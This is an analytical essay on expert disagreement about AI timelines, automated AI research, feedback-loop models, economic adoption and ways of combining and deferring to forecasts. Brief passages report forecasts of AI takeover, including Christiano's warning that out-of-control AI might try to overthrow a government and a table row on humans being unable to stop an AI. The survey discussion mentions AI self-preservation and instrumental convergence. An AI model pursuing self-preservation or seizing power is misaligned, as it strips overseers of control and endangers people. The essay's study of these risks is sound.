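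They also disagreed about how AI systems would treat people they vastly outnumber and outthink, and whether the mostly good behaviour of current AI is any guide. These questions are separate from timelines, but they help explain why a given date frightens some people much more than others.

### Are present methods enough?

Today's leading AI models learn from enormous amounts of text and then by trial and error on tasks with checkable results. Many experts doubt that this approach can produce AGI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce AGI. The survey defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at STEM research. Safety researchers were more likely to agree than academics or people in industry.

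One reason to doubt very short timelines is that current models learn poorly on the job. A new employee improves over months, while a model relies largely on notes from earlier work. Scott Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that such notes might not be a good enough substitute for real memory. He adds that AI may improve more slowly near the top of the human range, because there is less training data from people at that level.

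AI agents also have trouble judging their own work. Thompson's *The five most important debates in AI right now* describes a July study by an international team of scientists in which agents often could not tell when they had solved a problem adequately and persisted with unpromising approaches. The team repeated the study in September with newer models and got similar results.

Kokotajlo replies, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, that people have often said deep learning was about to hit a wall, and that these claims have a terrible record. That record is a good reason to distrust the next such claim, but it is weaker evidence that no barrier exists, since the critics may have named the wrong barriers.

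His better argument is that present methods only have to produce AI that can do AI research, and this AI can then find whatever ideas are still missing for AGI. In the debate with Erdil, he said that current limitations, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly once research was moving much faster.

If Kokotajlo is right, the remaining question is whether present methods can give AI good research judgement. Thompson cites a study in which Anthropic asked Claude for alternatives to decisions that researchers had got wrong. Claude's ability to suggest something better roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026. But improving on a decision that turned out badly is easier than choosing well from the start, so this result is compatible with the poor judgement the other team found.

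Companies could train better judgement by trial and error if they had a good way to score it. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) discusses this problem in reply to Cindy Wu, who argued that most of the work of making AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, replied that AI research already has such measures, including how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves.

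These measures do give researchers a way to tell whether a new training method works. They are less useful for teaching an AI which method to try next. An AI can attempt a coding exercise millions of times, but nobody can afford to test training methods that often, because one full test is a large training run that can take weeks and a great many chips.

Patel's video-game test would be a good way to settle this disagreement, since people learn new games quickly and current models don't. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027. That alone would not settle it, because an AI might need thousands of hours of practice with each game. If it learned unfamiliar games in about as many hours as a person, the main argument that an idea is missing would be much weaker.

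### Would automated research keep speeding itself up?

Erdil said the main difference between his view and Kokotajlo's was whether there will be a software-only singularity, in which the feedback loop between better AI and faster research runs for a long time without more chips or more data from the outside world. As an example of the result, he gave ten years of progress in six months.

Whether this happens depends on two effects that pull in opposite directions. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and call each doubling of its efficiency one step. After each step, the better AI does research faster, by a factor of *f*. But the easy ideas have gone, so the next step takes more research, by a factor of *k*. This gives:

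*time for the next step = time for the last step × k ÷ f*

If *f* is larger than *k*, each step takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If *f* is smaller, each step takes longer and progress slows.

Modest differences in these numbers can change a forecast by years. If the first step takes 12 months, each later step needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and each step doubles the speed of research, then the second step takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and five steps take about three years. But the AI researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments. If that wait means each step makes research only 1.3 times as fast, the second step takes almost 14 months, and five steps take nearly seven years.

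A loop that fades can still produce a lot of progress, especially if companies keep adding chips. It just doesn't produce an explosion.

Naam estimates that the real loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. If he is even roughly right, doubling or tripling one of his inputs would not cause an explosion. The AI Futures Project disagrees and expects progress to accelerate a lot once AI research is fully automated, though Kokotajlo admits some uncertainty.

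One of the methods Lifland and colleagues used is a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year. This prediction assumes a software-only singularity, so it can't be evidence that one will happen.

Their forecast of a SAR in 2027 depends much less on this crux, because they get 2027 even when they extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line. So even if Naam is right about the loop, a SAR could still arrive in 2027. In that case, it would speed up research for a while but would not lead to superintelligence within months.

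The evidence from AI companies conflicts. METR found that the rate of progress at Anthropic had doubled, but Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase at its own company. Many OpenAI employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, so a lack of AI use can't explain the small increase. A shortage of chips for experiments may limit how much AI can help, or one of the two measurements may be wrong.

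Neither result shows what would happen after full automation. Alexander says nobody knows how fast progress would be at a company with far more research talent than computing power. It could stall for lack of chips or become extremely fast. He prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly because Kokotajlo's depend on a many-step argument that chip shortages won't slow progress, which Alexander could not fully follow.

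An AI company could test this directly by giving its AI researchers a fixed number of chips and timing successive improvements of the same size. If each improvement took less time than the last over several rounds, that would be strong evidence against Naam's estimate. Faster progress without a fixed number of chips would not settle the question, because added chips could explain it.

### Would AI that excels at research soon excel at everything?

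People with short timelines often expect a SAR, which only has to excel at AI research, to lead quickly to a TED-AI. Mowshowitz, for example, writes that a company with a SAR will quickly have a TED-AI because it can use the SAR to build better AI.

Tadepalli points out that many people with long timelines reject this step. They think a SAR would make rapid progress on AI research and then have to wait for data from other fields, so METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds their view plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

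This crux strongly affects the forecasts. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that a SAR arrives in 2027 and a 40% chance that a TED-AI arrives by the end of that year. They must think that a SAR would lead to a TED-AI before the year ends in two out of three cases. Someone else could accept the 60% but think that getting from a SAR to a TED-AI takes at least two years, so they would put the chance of a TED-AI in 2027 close to zero.

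The argument for longer timelines is that an AI can practise coding on a computer, but not skills such as running an organisation or winning a war. Each attempt at those takes months or years, and afterwards people disagree about why it succeeded or failed.

Patel answers that advances in AI tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also works for generating text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and these models are now useful in many other fields. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize Problems but can't do the work of Patel's video editor. Still, it does almost everything better than GPT-3 did. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models.

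He also tested whether better data has to come from outside experts. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026 to measure how much each had improved pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Data explained more of the improvement than design did. But most of the gains from data came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field.

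That answers one version of the objection. The harder version is that people never fully write down some skills, such as knowing when a negotiation is about to fail, so better filtering won't add them to a collection of text.

Paul Christiano thinks an AI could acquire such skills after training. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He argues that people would have little chance of competing with such a system even if its makers trained it entirely inside a data centre. One reason, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), is that it would be good at learning from experience in the real world. It would not need to know how to run a company on its first day if it could learn much faster than a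 person.

Christiano's argument therefore depends partly on the first crux, since current models are bad at learning from experience. If AI researchers solved that problem, much of the case for a long delay would no longer hold.

We can look for some evidence before a SAR exists. If AI keeps improving quickly at mathematics and coding but is still a poor video editor or manager a year from now, those who expect a delay will have a stronger case. If it improves at those jobs about as quickly, without much new data from editors and managers, Patel's view will look better.

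### How fast would the economy change?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can control and whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it, not because they think it is unimportant.

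Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from building useful products and from the adoption of those products. Companies can develop a new method in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to establish that it is safe, retrain staff and reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They also distinguish capability from power. An AI may give very good advice without having the authority to act on it, and people can decide how much authority to give it.

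Narayanan debated Kokotajlo in June 2025. According to Limitless' *AI DEBATE*, Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion is approaching fast, while Narayanan thinks AI is a powerful but controllable technology that will reshape society slowly.

Alexander accepts that adoption is hard. Personal computers were invaluable for most jobs about 20 years before most jobs used them. But AI has so far spread faster than personal computers did, and he thinks a sufficiently capable AI could remove many of the usual obstacles. A company that adopted computers had to hire technical staff and buy specialist software. An AI could do that work itself and even plan how to train the employees.

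He expects regulation to cause the longest delays. But it held up Waymo's driverless cars for only about five years, and many jobs don't require government approval. He thinks success in those jobs would help AI win approval elsewhere.

Alexander gave a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would arrive by 2034. He made his other forecasts by estimating how much longer after that several further changes would take.

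| What happens after AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of those jobs | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
| AI is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI could produce a century of technological progress in a year, if it controlled laboratories and factories | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
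| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

His median date for AI that outdoes geniuses is six years earlier than his median date for AI doing half of knowledge work. Someone can therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption will be slow and still expect superhuman AI before most offices have changed much. AI companies can also use their own models for research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them.

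Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment in 2028, but a much weaker reason to doubt a SAR in 2027. The dispute about safety depends on whether an AI needs wide adoption before it can do catastrophic harm. Alexander thinks it probably needs either wide adoption or far greater intelligence, though an AI that was extremely good at persuasion might need neither.

The best evidence will come from unregulated jobs. If AI can do most of such a job and employers still haven't changed how they work five years later, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right that adoption is slow even without legal obstacles. If AI takes over such jobs within a year or two, and does much of the reorganising itself, the comparison with electricity will no longer hold.

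### Does discussion change people's minds?

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median probability of 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The institute called this an adversarial collaboration because the two sides worked together to find out why they disagreed.

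Neither group moved much towards the other. Participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds, but learning the answer to one of the best they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. This suggests that much of their disagreement was about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

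A simpler explanation, suggested by Field's survey, is that many experts have not come across the arguments. Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think its risks were overstated and we could always switch it off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

The first group knew less about AI safety research. Of all the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation.

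The clusters are looser than their labels suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 (1 would be a perfect match), so many people could hold beliefs from both clusters. Before reading the material in the survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with both.

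The sample is also weak. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the few safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would be a good place to start. That may help people who don't know them, but his data can't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The sceptics in the institute's experiment discussed the arguments at length and still barely changed their views, which is evidence against expecting too much from explanation.

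New evidence seems to change more minds than discussion does. Many people shortened their timelines within days of METR's report on Anthropic, although Tadepalli thinks they moved too quickly and finds the pattern suspiciously one-sided.

What happens in 2027 may not settle the argument between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Suppose Kokotajlo gives a 55% chance that AI research is fully automated that year, and Erdil gives 10% (a figure invented for this example). If it happens, the evidence will favour Kokotajlo's view by more than five to one. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour Erdil's view by only two to one, and Kokotajlo could reasonably still expect it in 2028.

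## What should a researcher believe when forecasters disagree?

Kokotajlo and Erdil may still disagree at the end of 2027, but anyone planning research before then needs a probability now. Few people have time to rebuild the forecasters' models and check every input. A researcher can move their estimate towards the estimates of people who seem equally well informed, or keep their own reading of the evidence. Philosophers have debated this choice for about twenty years, mostly with much simpler examples.

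### Splitting the difference

In a 2007 paper on the epistemology of disagreement, David Christensen imagines two friends who each work out in their heads what everyone at a restaurant table owes. They are equally good at arithmetic and have been right equally often. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that both should treat the two answers as about equally likely. The friend who got $43 can't reasonably use that answer as proof that the other made the mistake, because the other could say the same about $45.

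Adam Elga turned this into a general rule the same year, and philosophers call it the equal weight view. Under this rule, you estimate, before working on a question, how likely you are to be right if you and a particular other person disagree. If you then do disagree, that estimate should be your confidence that you are right. If it is 50%, the other person is your peer on that question. If it is 90%, you can keep most of your confidence.

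Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while a peer misreads it and says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, as if the original evidence no longer mattered. Kelly thinks the original evidence and the disagreement should both count, so the person who read the evidence correctly should move less.

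Kelly may well be right about who is more reasonable. But people who misread evidence usually feel as sure as people who read it correctly, so his view is hard to apply to oneself. He also accepts that if many peers independently reach the same conclusion, their opinions can outweigh one person's reading of the evidence.

Christensen allows you to dismiss an answer that is plainly absurd. If the friend says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can conclude that the friend made a mistake. A forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 is not absurd in this way, though some people treat it as if it were. A share larger than the bill is impossible, whereas very fast AI progress is only unfamiliar. In 2024, many experts would have found it absurd that AI would solve a Millennium problem within two years.

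### Who is a peer on AI timelines?

The friends at the restaurant can compare their records on past bills, but forecasters of a SAR have no such record because no SAR has arrived. Predicting next year's benchmark scores seems to be largely a separate skill.

Elga also noted that in moral and political disputes, such as those about abortion, two people who disagree usually disagree about many related questions. Once they set aside everything connected with the dispute, they have little left by which to judge each other's reliability. Similarly, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about AI timelines, but also about whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips and about what the good behaviour of current AI shows. Each could point to these related disagreements as proof that the other has poor judgement.

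Christensen would reject that. He holds that people should judge each other's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute, because otherwise anyone could dismiss all dissenters just for disagreeing.

A researcher can still compare how long people have studied the question, what evidence they have seen, what they stand to gain, and whether they publish forecasts that others can check. Sometimes the differences are clear. Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today*, an older review, noted signs that the AI researchers who answered surveys were not thinking very hard about the question. METR's staff have seen evidence from inside Anthropic that the public has not.

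Comparing forecasters' evidence and how long they have thought about the question doesn't always help. In *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, Erdil and Barnett (2025) discussed their disagreement about AGI timelines while on the same research team at Epoch AI. An outsider would struggle to say that either had much better evidence or had thought about it much longer.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

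In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that disagreements like this one are a reason for most people to have broad timelines, with probability spread over decades, rather than short or long ones.

His main reason is close to Elga's. Someone who is confident in a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that a dissenting peer sees the matter more clearly. But if they are peers, the dissenter will see it more clearly about half the time. The dissenters also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence and rules of thumb.

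Ord adds that the experts are unsure. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, each estimated when AI could replace people in 99% of the jobs then done remotely. Their medians were far apart, but their probability curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast for readers to adopt. Forecasts of superintelligence are even broader. In a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Forethought noted that Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

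Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. He gives about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years of his essay, published in early 2026.

Ord also thinks some of the apparent disagreement is only a difference of emphasis. People who worry about AI often stress that it could transform the world within a few years, since that matters a great deal even if it is unlikely. More cautious people stress that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true on his own distribution.

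Disagreement among forecasters doesn't entitle people to pick whichever date they like. Ord compares a minister who does so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also think it credible that it won't. Broad timelines also affect the choice of research projects, since there may be time for work that takes years to produce results.

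### Does the argument survive autumn 2026?

Ord's conclusion doesn't require treating all forecasters as peers, so a reader can give more weight to those with better evidence and still reach it. Suppose one group gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 and another gives it 10%. Equal weights produce 35%. A reader who trusts the first group three times as much gets 47.5%, which still leaves more than half of the probability after 2030. The combined distribution becomes narrow only if the reader gives nearly all the weight to one group and that group is confident.

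The broad shape is therefore fairly robust, but a researcher can infer surprisingly little from it about the next few years. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that TED-AI would arrive before January 2029, when the current presidential term ends. Ord gave transformative AI only about a 10% chance by then. Their milestones differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but both men had broad timelines, and Kokotajlo's probability was nearly three times Ord's.

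One forecaster who commented on Ord's essay gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The forecaster said that taking other experts' views into account made the distribution a bit wider and the median later, but also raised the probability of very short timelines, because some of those experts expected AI even sooner. A researcher should therefore not assume that accounting for disagreement always makes a forecast later.

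Ord restated his view on 2 July 2026 in an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). He kept the median of 2038 and the wide interval, and listed dismissing dissenting experts as one of 14 common errors. He also said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

Much of the strongest evidence for short timelines came later. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November. Several forecasts changed a lot. In his essay, Ord had cited Patel's median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person. By late November, Patel expected superintelligence, a much higher standard, by 2030.

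Ord's argument depends on experts disagreeing, and they still do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on daily work at OpenAI and Google to argue that the forecasts pointing to imminent superintelligence are badly misleading. Ord's essay cited Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In his November debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave 2040 for full automation, which is still more than a decade away. So the case for a broad distribution is about as good as it was in July.

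The case for Ord's particular numbers is weaker. His method is to mix the views of informed people, and those views have changed. In the same debate, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20% at most. The average is roughly a third, well above the 10% chance that Ord gave transformative AI over nearly the same period.

Ord can defend part of the gap. He thinks even a brilliant AI might start like an exceptional new graduate and take six months to twenty years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. A mixture of only two people's forecasts also depends heavily on which two people are chosen. Still, anyone who adopted Ord's curve in the spring because it reflected expert opinion should probably now assign more probability to the next three years.

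### How to combine three forecasts

Before combining forecasts, a researcher must check that they concern the same event. Another commenter on the Forethought essay objected that Ord's examples of transformative AI, such as doubling technological progress or making half of all people unemployable, could happen at quite different times. Ord agreed the term was vague but replied that a precise milestone can be a worse guide to what matters. A forecast about 99% of remote jobs, for instance, depends on how hard the last 1% are to automate. Precision matters more for combining forecasts than for Ord's purpose, because an average of answers to different questions has no clear meaning.

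Suppose three forecasters predict the same milestone and give it a 5%, 20% and 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The average probability is 25%.

A common alternative is to average the log-odds, which means converting each probability to odds and taking the geometric mean. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, 20% is 1 to 4, and 50% is 1 to 1. The combined odds are:

*∛(1/19 × 1/4 × 1/1) ≈ 1/4.24*

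Odds of 1 to 4.24 correspond to a probability of about 19%. The two rules differ because log-odds give more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100%. On that scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 50% to 9%.

| Three forecasts | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20%, 50% | 25% | 19% |
| 0.1%, 20%, 50% | 23% | 6% |
| 5%, 20%, 50%, with the last two counted as one opinion | 20% | 14% |

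Averaging the probabilities makes sense when the forecasters hold rival theories and the researcher doesn't know which is correct. For example, automated research might either keep speeding itself up or soon run short of chips, and in that case the truth isn't a compromise between the two. The researcher should estimate how likely the milestone is under each theory, then average those estimates, weighted by how plausible each theory is. Ord's mixture does this for whole distributions, so it keeps both the early dates and the late ones.

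Averaging the log-odds is easier to defend when people use much the same approach and differ because of small errors of judgement, as when three members of one group adjust the output of the same model by hand. The rule works badly if someone gives a very low probability without good reason. In the table, the combined forecast falls from 19% to 6% when one person moves from 5% to 0.1% and the other two don't change their forecasts.

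The rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose all three forecasters see a result that is twice as likely if the milestone is coming by 2028 as if it isn't. Their forecasts rise to about 10%, 33% and 67%, which average 37%. But someone who had combined the original forecasts into 25% before seeing the result would move to 40%.

The mismatch arises because the result is also evidence about the forecasters. It was more likely on the 50% forecaster's view than on the 5% forecaster's, so the 50% forecaster now deserves more weight. With the corrected weights, the average of the updated forecasts is also 40%. Averaging the log-odds gives 32% whether one averages before or after updating, with no change of weights. Anyone who averages probabilities should therefore revise the weights as evidence comes in, instead of keeping them equal.

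### Why three opinions can be worth fewer than three

Either average can understate the combined evidence when forecasters know different things. Suppose two forecasters both start at 20%, and each finds separate evidence that justifies moving to 50%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. Someone with both pieces should multiply by four twice, reaching 4:1, or 80%. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that pushing combined forecasts further from 50% made them more accurate in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, as one would expect if the forecasters had partly different information.

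But if both forecasters moved to 50% because they read the same report, the right answer is still 50%. Many of the forecasts that changed in November 2026 share a source, METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Statisticians have a formula for how much agreement is worth. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of *r*, then:

*number of independent opinions they are worth = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

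With a correlation of 0.6, three forecasters are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more people doesn't help much, because even a thousand would be worth less than 1.7. Nobody knows the real correlation among AI forecasters, but it is unlikely to be small, since they read the same benchmarks, know each other and often discuss their forecasts before publishing them.

A researcher can make a rough correction by grouping forecasts by their main source. In the example above, if the forecasters who said 20% and 50% relied on the same report, together they might get the same weight as the forecaster who said 5%. The averages then fall to 20% and 14%, as in the last row of the table.

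### How deference can mislead a whole field

Deference means adopting other people's forecasts because of who they are, without checking their reasons. Everyone has to do some of it. An interpretability researcher who deferred to nobody would need to become an expert in chip supply, economics and AI training before holding any view on timelines.

A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* describes how strong the effect can be. This person's median forecast for superintelligence was decades away after talking with some colleagues, but less than ten years away after talking with others, including Kokotajlo. The evidence about AI had hardly changed between those conversations.

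The person later settled towards the short end, but gave reasons that others could examine and dispute. One was OpenAI's release of the reasoning model o1, which suggested that leading companies could find new methods when the old ones stopped producing progress. Another was the argument in *AI 2027* that language models need to keep improving only at certain key skills.

A forecaster's reputation can make disagreement harder to weigh. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) warns that out-of-control AI might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, calls him one of the best-calibrated people he has met, but adds that Christiano has published little in recent years. Christiano has led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so he may well know things that the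 public doesn't. That is a good reason to study his argument closely. But strangers can't check his calibration, and his forecast is still one opinion, based partly on evidence that others have already used.

If enough people defer to each other, a field can reach a confident consensus on very little evidence. Economists call this an information cascade. Suppose the members of a group announce, one at a time, whether they think a milestone will arrive by 2030, and each has private evidence that is right two times in three. If the first two both say yes, a third person whose own evidence points to no should still say yes, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth person and everyone after are in the same position.

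A thousand people may then agree because of what the first two happened to see. If the first two disagree, their announcements cancel out and the process in effect starts again with the next pair. Such a group settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If all thousand had reported their private evidence instead, the majority would almost never be wrong. Each person in the cascade makes the best guess they can with the information available, but the later announcements contain no new information, and listeners can't tell that they don't.

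The usual remedy is to state separate numbers for an independent impression, based on the evidence and arguments a person has examined, and an all-things-considered view, which also takes account of what other people believe. The independent impression is more useful to others who are collecting opinions, but the all-things-considered view is the better guide to the person's own decisions.

The forecaster who gave a 50% chance of automated AI research within five years follows a version of this practice. To avoid cascades, they state probabilities close to their independent impression, but they admit that this impression is hard to separate from other experts' views after so many conversations with them.

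### Has deference made timelines too long or too short?

In the early 2020s, when the most influential forecast centred on the 2050s, Kokotajlo argued that cascades were one of the main reasons people's timelines were so long. He had asked readers of one of his posts for their independent impressions and their all-things-considered views, and the independent impressions were notably shorter. He also thought that people with short timelines often kept quiet, because others would find them strange or because they feared that publicising their arguments would help someone build dangerous AI.

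Kokotajlo himself called this weak evidence. People who read and answer a post by someone known for short timelines are not a typical sample. But the forecasts of that period were too late on many of the questions people can now check.

Critics now complain that short timelines have become the view people defer to. They say that many people in AI safety can repeat the arguments for short timelines but can't discuss them in depth, and that some funders turn down slow projects simply because "timelines are short". Others reply that it is normal to adopt someone else's argument, as long as one has thought about whether it is sound.

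Kokotajlo and these critics could both be right, because the prevailing view among people who work on AI risk has changed. Different groups may also be deferring in opposite directions. A computational physicist whose colleagues laugh at the idea of AGI faces different pressure than a junior safety researcher in Berkeley does.

A survey could use Kokotajlo's method and ask people in each group for both their independent impressions and their all-things-considered views. If a group's all-things-considered views are earlier, deference is making its timelines shorter. The answers would show how much of the apparent consensus rests on people's own examination of the evidence, though not which number is more accurate.

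### Do people react too strongly to news of fast progress?

Tadepalli thinks people react to news in a suspiciously asymmetric way. When METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, some people posted that they felt physically ill. But the evidence he cites from OpenAI and Google DeepMind points the other way.

Mowshowitz agrees that some people are overreacting, but he sees most of the large changes of mind as late corrections, and he asks what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. In an earlier post, he wrote that a major change of mind in response to the report was probably wise, but was also a sign of an earlier mistake.

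His argument relies on a rule of probability. A forecaster who knows that a report is coming should already have taken account of what it will probably contain. For any future report:

*probability today = (chance of result A × probability after A) + (chance of result B × probability after B)*

Suppose that in October someone gave a SAR in 2027 a 30% chance and thought METR was 80% likely to find a large speedup. When METR does find one, that person can't consistently go above 37.5%, because 80% of 37.5% is already the full 30%. A second person who also started at 30%, but thought the finding only 20% likely, could reasonably jump to 60%, provided they would have dropped to 22.5% if METR had found no large speedup.

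By the same rule, nobody should say "my timelines will probably be shorter next year". Someone who expects to give the milestone a higher probability after the next few model releases already accepts the reasons for the higher number and should adopt it now.

But a large change of mind doesn't prove that someone made a mistake. Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as METR estimated, and events that unlikely do sometimes happen. To establish a mistake, Mowshowitz has to show that the result was predictable from what people knew in October. Anthropic's published figures support him, but METR's staff and Ryan Greenblatt had expected less, so the result can't have been obvious.

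A forecaster who revises several times in the same direction isn't necessarily biased. If superhuman AI is close, most reliable evidence will point that way. Breakthroughs also make headlines, while evidence for longer timelines is often something that didn't happen, such as another month in which no company replaced its researchers. Sensible people may therefore react publicly to a breakthrough but lengthen their timelines without announcing it when an expected change doesn't happen.

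Median dates are a particularly poor test of bias, because the rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a milestone arrives in 2028 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2050, and will learn next year which is correct. The median is 2028 today and will be either 2028 or 2050 next year, so on average it will move later even though the forecaster has done nothing wrong.

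We can test Tadepalli's charge more fairly by checking whether the same people respond to comparable evidence for shorter and for longer timelines. Anyone who shortened their timeline by several years because of METR's report should have lengthened it at least somewhat on learning how often AI fails at everyday tasks inside OpenAI and Google, unless they had expected those failures.

An individual's simplest safeguard is to list the possible results before the next report of this kind appears, with the probability of each and the forecast it would lead to. If every result would make the forecast earlier, either the forecast should already be earlier or the list is missing a possible result.

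## What is lost when researchers decline to engage?

Listing the possible results of METR's next report makes sense only for someone who thinks forecasts of AI timelines are worth the time, and many researchers don't. Some have read a forecast and found it weak. Others haven't read one and don't plan to. A few think the question of when AGI will arrive is unscientific, so nobody should try to answer it.

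Someone who has examined a forecast and a thousand experts who haven't read it might all say "I don't believe AI will take over AI research in 2027". The person who examined it can name the assumption that fails, and other people can check it. The experts' disbelief shows only what they thought before the forecast came out.

*Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, by Internet of Bugs, treats the whole question as improper. It argues that no evidence could count against these predictions, because the people who make them just move the date. That is a fair criticism of anyone who moves the date every year and never admits a miss. But a forecast with a probability and a deadline can fail, and after 2027 we can score the forecasts of a SAR in that year.

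Sarma and colleagues describe a more careful objection, that AGI is not a single threshold. An AI can be an expert programmer and still fail at simple physical reasoning. An AI that beats people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields remain. This is a good reason to distrust the question "when will AGI arrive?", but a much weaker reason to distrust forecasts of a narrow milestone such as the Automated Coder.

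### The case for declining

Scientists have to ignore most of the claims that reach them. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or attempts to square the circle. Nobody had yet proved that either was impossible, but the academy had read so many worthless submissions that it decided examining more would waste its members' time.

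A researcher could reasonably say the same about AGI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

The forecasts also lack the kind of evidence scientists normally ask for. AGI has never arrived, so nobody can test a forecasting model on earlier cases. Small teams build these models, choose many of the inputs by intuition and publish the results themselves. Someone good with spreadsheets can justify almost any conclusion that way.

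Money is another reason for suspicion. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus calls such scenarios "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise enormous sums if investors believe that AGI is close. The companies can also influence the evidence. Sarma and colleagues recall that OpenAI funded the math benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's score.

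Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a broader version of this argument in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", saying that people in and around AI face steady pressure towards short timelines because a breakthrough that seems close attracts funding and attention. She used "scam" in a sense that allows for sincere belief, since a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not the person who runs it believes in it.

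Taylor also objected to people who said their reasons for expecting AGI soon were too dangerous to publish, because nobody could then check those reasons. Her objection still applies, since Kokotajlo mentions in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that private information pushes him towards somewhat shorter timelines. A forecaster with private information can at least say how much of the forecast depends on it.

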